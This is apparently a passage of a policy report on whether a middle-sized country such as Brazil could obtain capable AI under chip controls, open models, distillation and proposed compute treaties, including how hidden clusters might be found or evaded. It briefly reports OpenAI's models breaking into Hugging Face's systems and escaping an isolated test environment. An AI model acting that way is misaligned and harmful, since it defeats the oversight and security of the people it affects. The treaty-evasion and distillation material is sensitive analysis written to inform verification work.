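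Huawei's production problems currently help the cartel restrict the supply of chips, because China has few to spare whatever its policy, but this may change. Epoch AI describes an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production in which Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The 145,000 needed to match Grok 4 would then be about 1 per cent of a year's output. Frontier models will be far more capable than Grok 4 by then, but a treaty meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading could no longer rely on China's shortage of chips, so it would need China's agreement before that point.

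China might prefer to restrict its sales if it came to fear what its customers could do, such as designing a pathogen that reached China. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", and the two governments have begun to discuss warning each other about AI incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This fear would justify withholding very large clusters or limiting what buyers do with them, but it would hardly justify refusing Brazil a machine for a Portuguese language model.

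Washington could also offer to loosen its chip controls, which was among Xi's main requests at that summit, if China limited its own chip exports. But China would then have more computing power and could more easily spare chips for export if the deal broke down. Beijing would also want to know that American companies were turning down the same customers, since it would have little reason to refuse an order from Brazil, for example, if Nvidia then filled it.

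China's recent diplomacy suggests it is unlikely to join the United States in a cartel that restricts chips. In July it launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If China helped the United States deny chips to developing countries, it would lose much of the goodwill it has been trying to build. An agreement that applied the same limits to China and the United States would be easier to defend.

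### What China can do that Brazil cannot

China has been able to put pressure on the United States over the controls. After it cut off rare earth minerals and magnets, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales, which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said was necessary to restart the shipments, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Brazil also has some leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, mentions Brazil's energy resources as something the United States wants. The memo also warns that such leverage may work only once, since the other side will then look for alternatives. A Brazilian threat to withhold power for future data centres would hurt less, and more slowly, than an embargo on minerals that American factories need now.

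China can also afford to build replacements. According to King's College London, a state fund of about $138 billion invests in AI, chips and other advanced technology. Chinese companies make processors, memory and much of the related equipment, and the domestic market is large enough to keep them in business while their products are worse than Nvidia's. Huawei's existing data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Brazil's whole August package would cover about 7 per cent of that cost.

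Smuggling is easier for China as well. Reselling controlled chips is legal there, so buyers can find them on a fairly open market, and Chinese firms can repair and support them without Nvidia. Brazil could tolerate a similar trade, but it would risk far more than China does, because it still hopes to buy American chips legally and a record of smuggling would count against its licence applications.

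Despite these advantages, China is several months behind in models and about four years behind in chips. A middle-sized country such as Brazil would do much worse if every supplier refused to sell to it, and might never train even a modest model on new hardware of its own. But Brazil could buy from China, while China had no rival supplier to turn to in 2022.

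## Open models, copying and falling costs

A country that gets few chips from either the United States or China can still acquire capable AI. It can download a finished model, train its own model on the answers of a better one, or wait until the amount of compute it needs falls to what it can obtain.

### What a downloaded model provides

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold a terabyte of weights with some room to spare. If the Macaíba machine has 3,100 H100s, it could run about 190 copies of a model that size.

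A Brazilian ministry running its own copy of an open model would be safe from cutoffs and foreign monitoring. Its engineers could also change the model's safeguards, though an attacker could remove them just as easily. Hugging Face turned to an open model in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Roytburg reports that its chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards had blocked American closed models from helping with the defence, so his team used an open Chinese model.

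A country that downloads an open model's weights can adapt the model, but its engineers cannot learn from the weights alone how to repeat the training or make the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. A Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and training code of its national model, but that model is not at the frontier.

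A country that wants newer open models also depends on developers continuing to publish them, and companies sometimes change their policies. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next models closed, at least at first. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success.

Open weights are a serious problem for a regime that wants to cap capabilities. To keep a capability out of Brazil, it would have to stop American and Chinese companies from publishing models that have it. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The November chip rule also deleted the export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes. The classification covered only closed models, so deleting it doesn't change what Brazil can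 download, but the United States no longer has a standing category for controlling exports of weights. A new rule could restrict future models, but copies already in circulation would remain available.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that distrusts Chinese models could therefore use an American one and be about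 three months further behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photos, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The second figure comes from Epoch AI, which compares the four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The furniture test is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the cyber result is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to ordinary work.

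These measures exclude models that companies use internally but have not released, so the true frontier is further ahead than they show. But seven months is still a short delay. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. A country could get a capability like this by using the open model, without a training programme of its own.

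### Training on another model's answers

A developer that wants its own model can save a good deal of work by copying the abilities of a stronger one. Distillation usually works like this:

1. The developer collects a large number of questions and tasks in the field it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It gives them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out.
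3. It throws away the bad answers. It can test computer code by running it, and in other fields it can ask a model to grade the results.
4. It trains its own model, called the student, to predict the remaining answers, adjusting the weights as in ordinary training.

The student model learns from worked solutions produced by a teacher model, whose developer spent a lot of compute building it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Developers routinely use their own models as teachers to make smaller, cheaper versions.

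OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors train on their models' answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

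Anthropic argues that these campaigns make chip controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. It also says that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it stands to benefit from this interpretation. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, also describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

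The compute savings from distillation are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small students also perform much worse than the model they copy. On a mathematics competition test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while students trained on its outputs scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Some skills also seem to require large amounts of trial and error by the student itself, and copying does not replace the compute this takes.

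Governments have mostly left companies to deal with distillation, which Reuters notes is not illegal. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the US executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put Chinese developers of open models on its list of restricted companies. Washington was relying on bans on government purchases of Chinese models and on support for American open models. Anthropic, meanwhile, made it harder for users to extract its models' reasoning.

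Safeguards against distillation may be starting to work. The Business Times reported in late November that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, which an anonymous source blamed partly on better safeguards. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an older model, that same week.

A Brazilian laboratory could avoid these safeguards by running an open-weight teacher model on its own machines. The foreign developer would then have no accounts to close or traffic to inspect. The teacher would be several months behind the frontier, but that would hardly matter for a first national model.

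### The same capability for less compute

The Macaíba machine could provide about 1/240 of the compute available for a frontier training run. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of five, the effective gap would shrink to about 50-fold. Brazil could close the rest by waiting, because better algorithms and data each year reduce the compute needed to reach any given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for most of it.

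The waiting time follows from a short calculation. Suppose the leaders' best model took an amount of compute C, and a follower has C divided by some gap, such as 50. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, then after t years it is C divided by that factor multiplied by itself t times. The follower can train an equally good model once the requirement has fallen as far as the gap, so:

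delay in years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly improvement)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a 50-fold gap and a threefold yearly improvement, the delay is 3.91 / 1.10, or about 3.6 years.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly improvement, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli still found that estimates disagreed by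 a factor of ten.

| Yearly improvement | Delay with a 50-fold gap | Delay with a 240-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5.6 years | 7.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 50-fold (high end) | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |

The best guess is that, even without distillation, a machine like Macaíba could train a model as good as today's best by about spring 2029, which happens to be roughly when the machine might be delivered.

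The compute needed to reach a given level of capability can fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it calls the figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much, and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index (148 against 150). On the more realistic estimate, Macaíba could provide 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 90-day run, about 1.7 times what Kimi K2.5 took. Brazil would still need a team as good as Moonshot's. Better algorithms also may not explain all of the saving in compute, since Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude.

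The formula could make catching up look easier than it is, for two reasons. Some estimates of algorithmic progress already include the benefit of distillation and other machine-written training data, so dividing the gap by five and then applying the tenfold rate may count part of that saving twice. A country that lost access to strong teacher models would also progress more slowly than the historical average.

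The other reason is that some improvements work best in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two such improvements, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. In its experiments, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the study extrapolates from these small experiments to runs many thousands of times larger. Brazil could already use both improvements at the scale of Macaíba. It would mainly miss future methods that help only in runs much larger than it could afford.

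### Reaching today's level while falling behind

If a follower takes 1.7 years to reach today's frontier, the leaders will have advanced by then. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present capability.

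Suppose algorithms improve tenfold a year and the leaders increase their compute fivefold a year. The leaders' effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, so a follower with a fiftieth of their compute today is one year behind. If the follower gets no more chips, it improves only tenfold a year and takes 1.7 years to reach the leaders' present level. By then it is 1.7 years behind, and the leaders have about 770 times its compute. To stay only one year behind, it would have to increase its own compute fivefold every year.

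*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious figure for the leaders, a tenfold yearly increase from chips, spending and algorithms combined. At that rate, the follower starts 1.7 years behind instead of one. In either case, a country can get past a fixed ceiling by waiting, but it does not become a leader that way.

These calculations concern the cost of training a model, not the price of using one. Mozilla reports that one open model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 on a quality index at 30 per cent of the price. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits or engineers find ways to serve more customers with each chip. A company can also distil an expensive model into a small one and sell access to it cheaply, but someone still had to pay to train the expensive one. A steep fall in prices helps Brazil as a customer but is little evidence that it could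 train the model itself.

### Small sites, researchers and AI engineers

A country with scattered chips might be able to use them together to train a model. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after almost every step, which requires very fast connections and usually a single large site. In distributed training, each site can work alone for many steps before sending its changes to the others, so slower links between cities may be enough.

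Brazil would need about 960 H100s to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days. Ten universities could each host 96 of them in twelve servers, whose chips would draw about 67 kilowatts. Training would probably take longer than at a single site, but no building would need a special power connection. This approach helps much less at the frontier, where 145,000 H100s would fill about 1,500 such sites. Distributing the training does not reduce the number of chips a country needs. Barnett treats the training of dangerous models across many small clusters as a future possibility that a treaty based on monitoring large data centres would have to prepare for.

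Knowledge is easier to move than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can contribute meaningfully to frontier development. It also cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than one server of eight H100 chips provides. A small Brazilian team could therefore make useful discoveries, but it would have trouble proving them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

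Other laboratories often copy a breakthrough within months once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some have left OpenAI for France's Mistral.

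But the richest companies can copy and recruit as well. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Brazil would struggle to outbid the American companies or DeepSeek, and its best graduates have good reasons to leave. A treaty that closed frontier projects in the leading countries might lead researchers to move in the other direction. Barnett warns that they could move to states that refuse monitoring.

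AI agents can do some of the work of human engineers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that by mid-2026, on about 8 per cent of their working days, contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex added code that would once have taken very high effort, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its rapid growth. A country short of engineers could run such models in its own data centre.

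These agents probably help the leaders more, because the leading companies have better models, including some they have not released, and more chips to run them on. Tadepalli's mathematical model of AI research assumes that extra copies of a weak system cannot fully replace a strong one, because the tasks the weak system can't do delay the rest. If that is right, Brazil could not fully make up for having an older model by running thousands of copies of it.

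Tadepalli also considers whether automated research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people, which happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. The delay formula would then be unreliable, since the yearly improvement would no longer be constant. The leaders might pull far ahead if they kept their new methods secret, or the methods might leak and let a small national project catch up much faster than the table suggests.

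### What keeps the gap open

The leaders' spending is the most dependable obstacle for followers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the large cloud companies' investment has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as today's. A slowdown in investment would help followers a good deal, because algorithmic progress could continue for a while despite the slowdown.

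Companies can slow copying by keeping new methods secret, publishing a model's answers without its reasoning, or withholding the model entirely, which leaves competitors with nothing to distil. If the US government made its 2026 restrictions on who may use new models permanent, open models might fall further behind, although Chinese companies could still publish models they built themselves.

Countries also need chips to run a model. Reasoning models can often give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a country with more chips can get better results from the same weights. Epoch AI finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Each of the 190 copies that Macaíba could run would handle many users at once, but together they would have to serve a country of more than 200 million people, and they could run only when nobody was using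 the machine to train another model.

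## Treaty proposals and how a secret project would be detected

Most ways around chip controls depend on the leading developers, who release open models, discover cheaper training methods and produce the model outputs that others train on. A treaty that stopped the leaders would therefore also slow the countries behind them, which export controls cannot do. But the leaders would have to accept limits, and each member would want evidence that the others were complying.

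### A ban at 10²⁴ operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. MIRI thinks that could take decades.

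Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the draft sets its limits well below the present frontier:

- Members ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP are free of controls.
- Developers may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the treaty.

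The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models. MIRI chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse sales to everyone else. Non-members would need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force.

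### What Brazil could still train

Brazil's planned computer in Macaíba is far from the frontier, yet it could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within days. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would take just under five days with 6,200 H100s, the number it would have if the whole budget went on chips, and about nine days with a more realistic 3,100. At $3 per chip-hour, anyone could rent enough chips to reach the limit for about $2 million.

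| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2, the small "sovereign" model | 5.7 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 90 days on 3,100 H100s in Macaíba | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

Brazil could therefore train a model with up to 17 times the compute of EngGPT2, but not the "strategically sufficient" model that Malagon and colleagues thought it could afford. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Most small models for factories and mines would fall below the lower threshold.

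Brazil could also keep running existing models. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and accepts that a treaty could not recall those whose weights have been published. One copy of a leading open model can run on two eight-chip servers, which contain exactly 16 H100s. A Brazilian ministry could therefore run its own copy without inspections, but a service for millions of people would need a declared site.

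American and Chinese companies would keep their finished models too, including the closed ones. The treaty would preserve their lead while preventing Brazil from training equivalents. The effect on Brazil would depend on what developers had published before the treaty began. If open models were about three months behind closed ones, as they are now, Brazil would lose little capability but would still depend on foreign-designed models.

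### Permission from Washington and Beijing

The draft gives most of the power to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Both must agree to its decisions, and either can veto proposals from the technical body. The council can amend the treaty for all member states without their ratification. Other states may suggest amendments, and the council decides whether to invite them to its discussions or admit them as full members.

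For Brazil, this would mean asking two foreign governments for permission to train anything much larger than a research model. An American and a Chinese on-site inspector would both have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP in writing. The technical body's staff would see all the training code and data, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Brazil could buy chips more easily than under the November 2026 rule, but it would lose sovereign AI, meaning the ability to build and change its models without another state's consent.

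Inspections would also be unequal. A member that suspected a secret project could request a short-notice "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Because the council must decide unanimously, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory, but a country without a council seat, such as Brazil, could not.

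MIRI defends the arrangement as reflecting where power over AI already lies, and argues that a small council can respond quickly to technical change. The United States and China would also have good reason to watch each other closely, which would give smaller members some protection, though less if the two agreed to relax the rules for themselves.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit. For Brazil, that would include the Macaíba machine. A country that depended on its AI data centres would find it very hard to leave.

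### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is much less restrictive. It borrows the central bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accept inspections and may then import nuclear technology for peaceful use. Each country would regulate its own large training runs, and an international AI agency would check that it did so properly. A country that passed could buy advanced AI chips in large quantities, while members would stop selling to one that failed until it complied.

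Belfield would concentrate regulation on the largest training runs and notes that governments have tended to use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. That is 100 times MIRI's limit and ten times what 3,100 H100s could do in 90 days. Under that threshold, Brazil could probably train any model it can now afford, but it would have to pass laws and set up a regulator for frontier projects even though it has no such projects.

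The agreement would need only a few founding members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main stages of chip production. Belfield expects China to stay outside at first because it objects to the export controls the agreement would build on. This mattered less in 2024, when Belfield wrote the paper and thought rival supply chains were years if not decades away. Huawei now makes enough chips to supply a project the size of Macaíba, so a country that failed its inspection might buy chips from China instead.

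Belfield also anticipates the complaint that such an agreement would be as unfair as the nuclear one, allowing only some states to have a dangerous technology. Belfield replies that export controls already restrict chips, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. This argument has become stronger for Brazil since November 2026. A published set of safeguards would be easier to satisfy than a licensing system in which American officials can refuse a sale on foreign policy grounds. But the countries that make the chips would still strongly influence what counted as compliance.

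### How a limit might end

Governments might refuse to sign a treaty with no clear end. Finke's paper, presented in July 2026, examines when the members of a treaty should relax a cap on training compute. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must achieve before the cap can rise. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

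The notice period is based on a hypothetical case where a country outside the treaty buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, so the outsider could be a country such as Brazil.

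Finke's example also assumes a cap close to what a large American data centre can do. Under MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in a month without building anything large. A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but many more countries could exceed it, which would give members many more possible reasons to withdraw.

The three proposals would treat a country like Brazil quite differently:

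| | MIRI draft | Belfield | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No advanced chips for states without approved safeguards | A cap on training compute that members can raise |
| Who decides | The United States and China | Chip-producing states, with an international agency | The members together, advised by a new organisation |
| What Brazil gains by joining | Easier chip purchases and a halt by the leaders | Chips, and freedom to train most models | A say in when the cap rises |
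| Cost of leaving | 12 months' notice and the loss of its large clusters | No more advanced chips from members | Four months' notice |

### Finding hidden chips

The Macaíba computer would be easy to find because the government has published its location and specifications. If Brazil joined the MIRI treaty and then hid 3,000 H100s in an unmarked building, those chips would be harder to find.

MIRI's researchers rated how much various methods would help foreign governments find clusters of different sizes. The ratings are informed guesses, not test results. A dash means a method would be of little use.

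| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Watching the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Interviews and informants | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
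| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Electricity use | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Tracking through chip software | – | – | Some use | Some use |

Satellites can find the largest data centres by their substations, cooling equipment and waste heat. A site with 3,000 chips has these too, but on a scale that would look ordinary in an industrial district. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and conclude that this is too little to reveal a secret site. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, and data centres used over 80 per cent of their electricity for work other than AI. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so the same computing power will be harder to spot each year.

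Sales records are more promising, because Brazil would have to import every chip. In the registry Belfield describes, each advanced chip has a unique number, and sellers report every change of ownership. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Auditors could then visit a random sample of owners to check that they still had their chips. If 3,000 were missing, the registry would show who had them last, but not where they had gone.

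A registry works badly for chips sold before it existed, so MIRI proposes that each country inventory its clusters within 120 days. A registry also depends on honest sellers, and a hidden Brazilian site would need less than half a per cent of the computing power that smugglers are thought to have moved into China by the end of 2025. The registry would be useful for Huawei chips only if China contributed its own records.

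The people who install the cooling, connect the power, repair the servers or write the training code might also reveal a secret project. The MIRI draft would protect such whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying them as well, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

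Inspectors would most likely discover several thousand chips in Brazil by following up a gap in the sales records or a tip from someone who worked at the site. If they got inside, they would immediately recognise the racks and cooling equipment. Satellite images could help to check a tip but probably would not raise the first suspicion.

Scattered chips are much harder to find. About 320 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. An organiser could spread them over 21 sites, each with no more than the permitted 16 chips. Each site's chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to attract attention. This would be illegal under MIRI's draft, which counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

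Scher and Thiergart think a state could divide a frontier-sized training run among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for suspicious buildings. When they wrote, AI chip production needed fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch at that stage.

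### Checking what a known machine is doing

Brazil could also break the treaty on a publicly known machine, Macaíba, by hiding a banned training run among the many legitimate jobs that universities and companies would run there. At 40 per cent of peak performance, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, and Macaíba's 3,100 chips provide 27 million a year. Inspectors would therefore need to account for more than 97 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule out such a run.

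Scher and Thiergart describe how they might try:

1. The data centre keeps a register of every job, with its code, data and running time.
2. Inspectors choose some jobs and run parts of them again on a computer that both sides trust.
3. They compare the results with the register.
4. They add up the time that remains unexplained and check that it is too short for a banned run.

The main obstacle is building a computer that both sides trust. The inspected country must be sure that it will not leak military or commercial secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it. Governments would need to start building such computers well before a treaty took effect. Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from a chip's power consumption, but a state could probably disguise the pattern.

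A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly but give the group only a slow link to the outside, which could carry the text of questions and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment. The method suits a data centre that runs finished models, but it would seriously hamper a research machine like Macaíba, whose users also want to train large models legally.

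Chips could also be used to verify their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,000 kilometres away. However, if an engineer extracted the key, another device could sign the replies while the chip was somewhere else.

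A more ambitious design puts a second, tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip. It could record the contents of the chip's memory or stop the chip from connecting to unauthorised partners. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In its treaty draft a year later, MIRI reported no significant progress and expected secure mechanisms to take another two to five years.

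Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development, but they think that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors who live near a data centre, install cameras and count the chips do not need a secure location signal. Such inspections would be cheap and fairly effective for one public computer in Brazil, but governments would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors into military data centres in the United States and China.

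More capable AI could weaken all of these methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that data-centre attacks that now take about a thousand people several years could become far more common once AI systems can do experts' work. They also warn that security features built into hardware are slow to replace. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. AI could also help inspectors, for instance by reading code, if both sides trusted the model.

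### Limits on research

Better algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap on compute, so the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict applied work in fields such as medicine and climate science.

These rules would affect Brazil even if it never trained a large model. Brazil's RISC-V chip partnership would probably count as restricted research if it aimed at competitive AI processors. Distributed training, which could let Brazilian universities combine their small clusters, might also count. Members would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research, and American and Chinese officials could interview Brazilian researchers.

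Restrictions on AI research would be even harder to verify than restrictions on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible methods, from informants and search warrants to auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, and acknowledges that some are not ready. Software that reads a company's code for forbidden experiments would have to work every time, resist attempts to fool it and not sabotage the inspection itself. Lie detectors are unreliable. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but none has ever done so.

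Eight H100 chips are enough for many useful experiments, and Aaron Scher writes in his paper that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The larger experiments that researchers need to confirm their ideas are easier to detect. A ban on research would therefore probably be better at stopping big, expensive advances than small ones.

### Cheating and outdated limits

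One objection to any treaty is that it binds only the countries that obey it. Brazil would find it difficult to cheat because it has a free press and public tenders, but a more secretive government might manage it. Supporters can reply that a treaty needn't catch everyone to work. Most companies, investors and researchers obey the law, and Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

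The harm from cheating also depends on who cheats. A 90-day run on 3,000 hidden H100s would use about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. For the first few years, the resulting model would probably be weaker than the models American and Chinese companies had kept from before the treaty. The United States and China could do far more harm by cheating because they have most of the chips. A treaty that lets them block inspections of their own territory is therefore weakest where the risk is greatest, although MIRI would also let each use its intelligence services to watch the other.

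A fixed compute limit also permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the MIRI draft allows. At the rate MIRI uses, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continues, a developer that obeys the limit could match Grok 4 in 5.7 years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take 2.7 years.

MIRI proposes restricting research and letting officials change the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. If progress slowed to a tenth of its usual pace, the upper end of Scher's estimate, matching Grok 4 under the cap would take 27 to 57 years. But the relationship between effort and progress is unlikely to be that simple, particularly if AI systems can do the research in secret.

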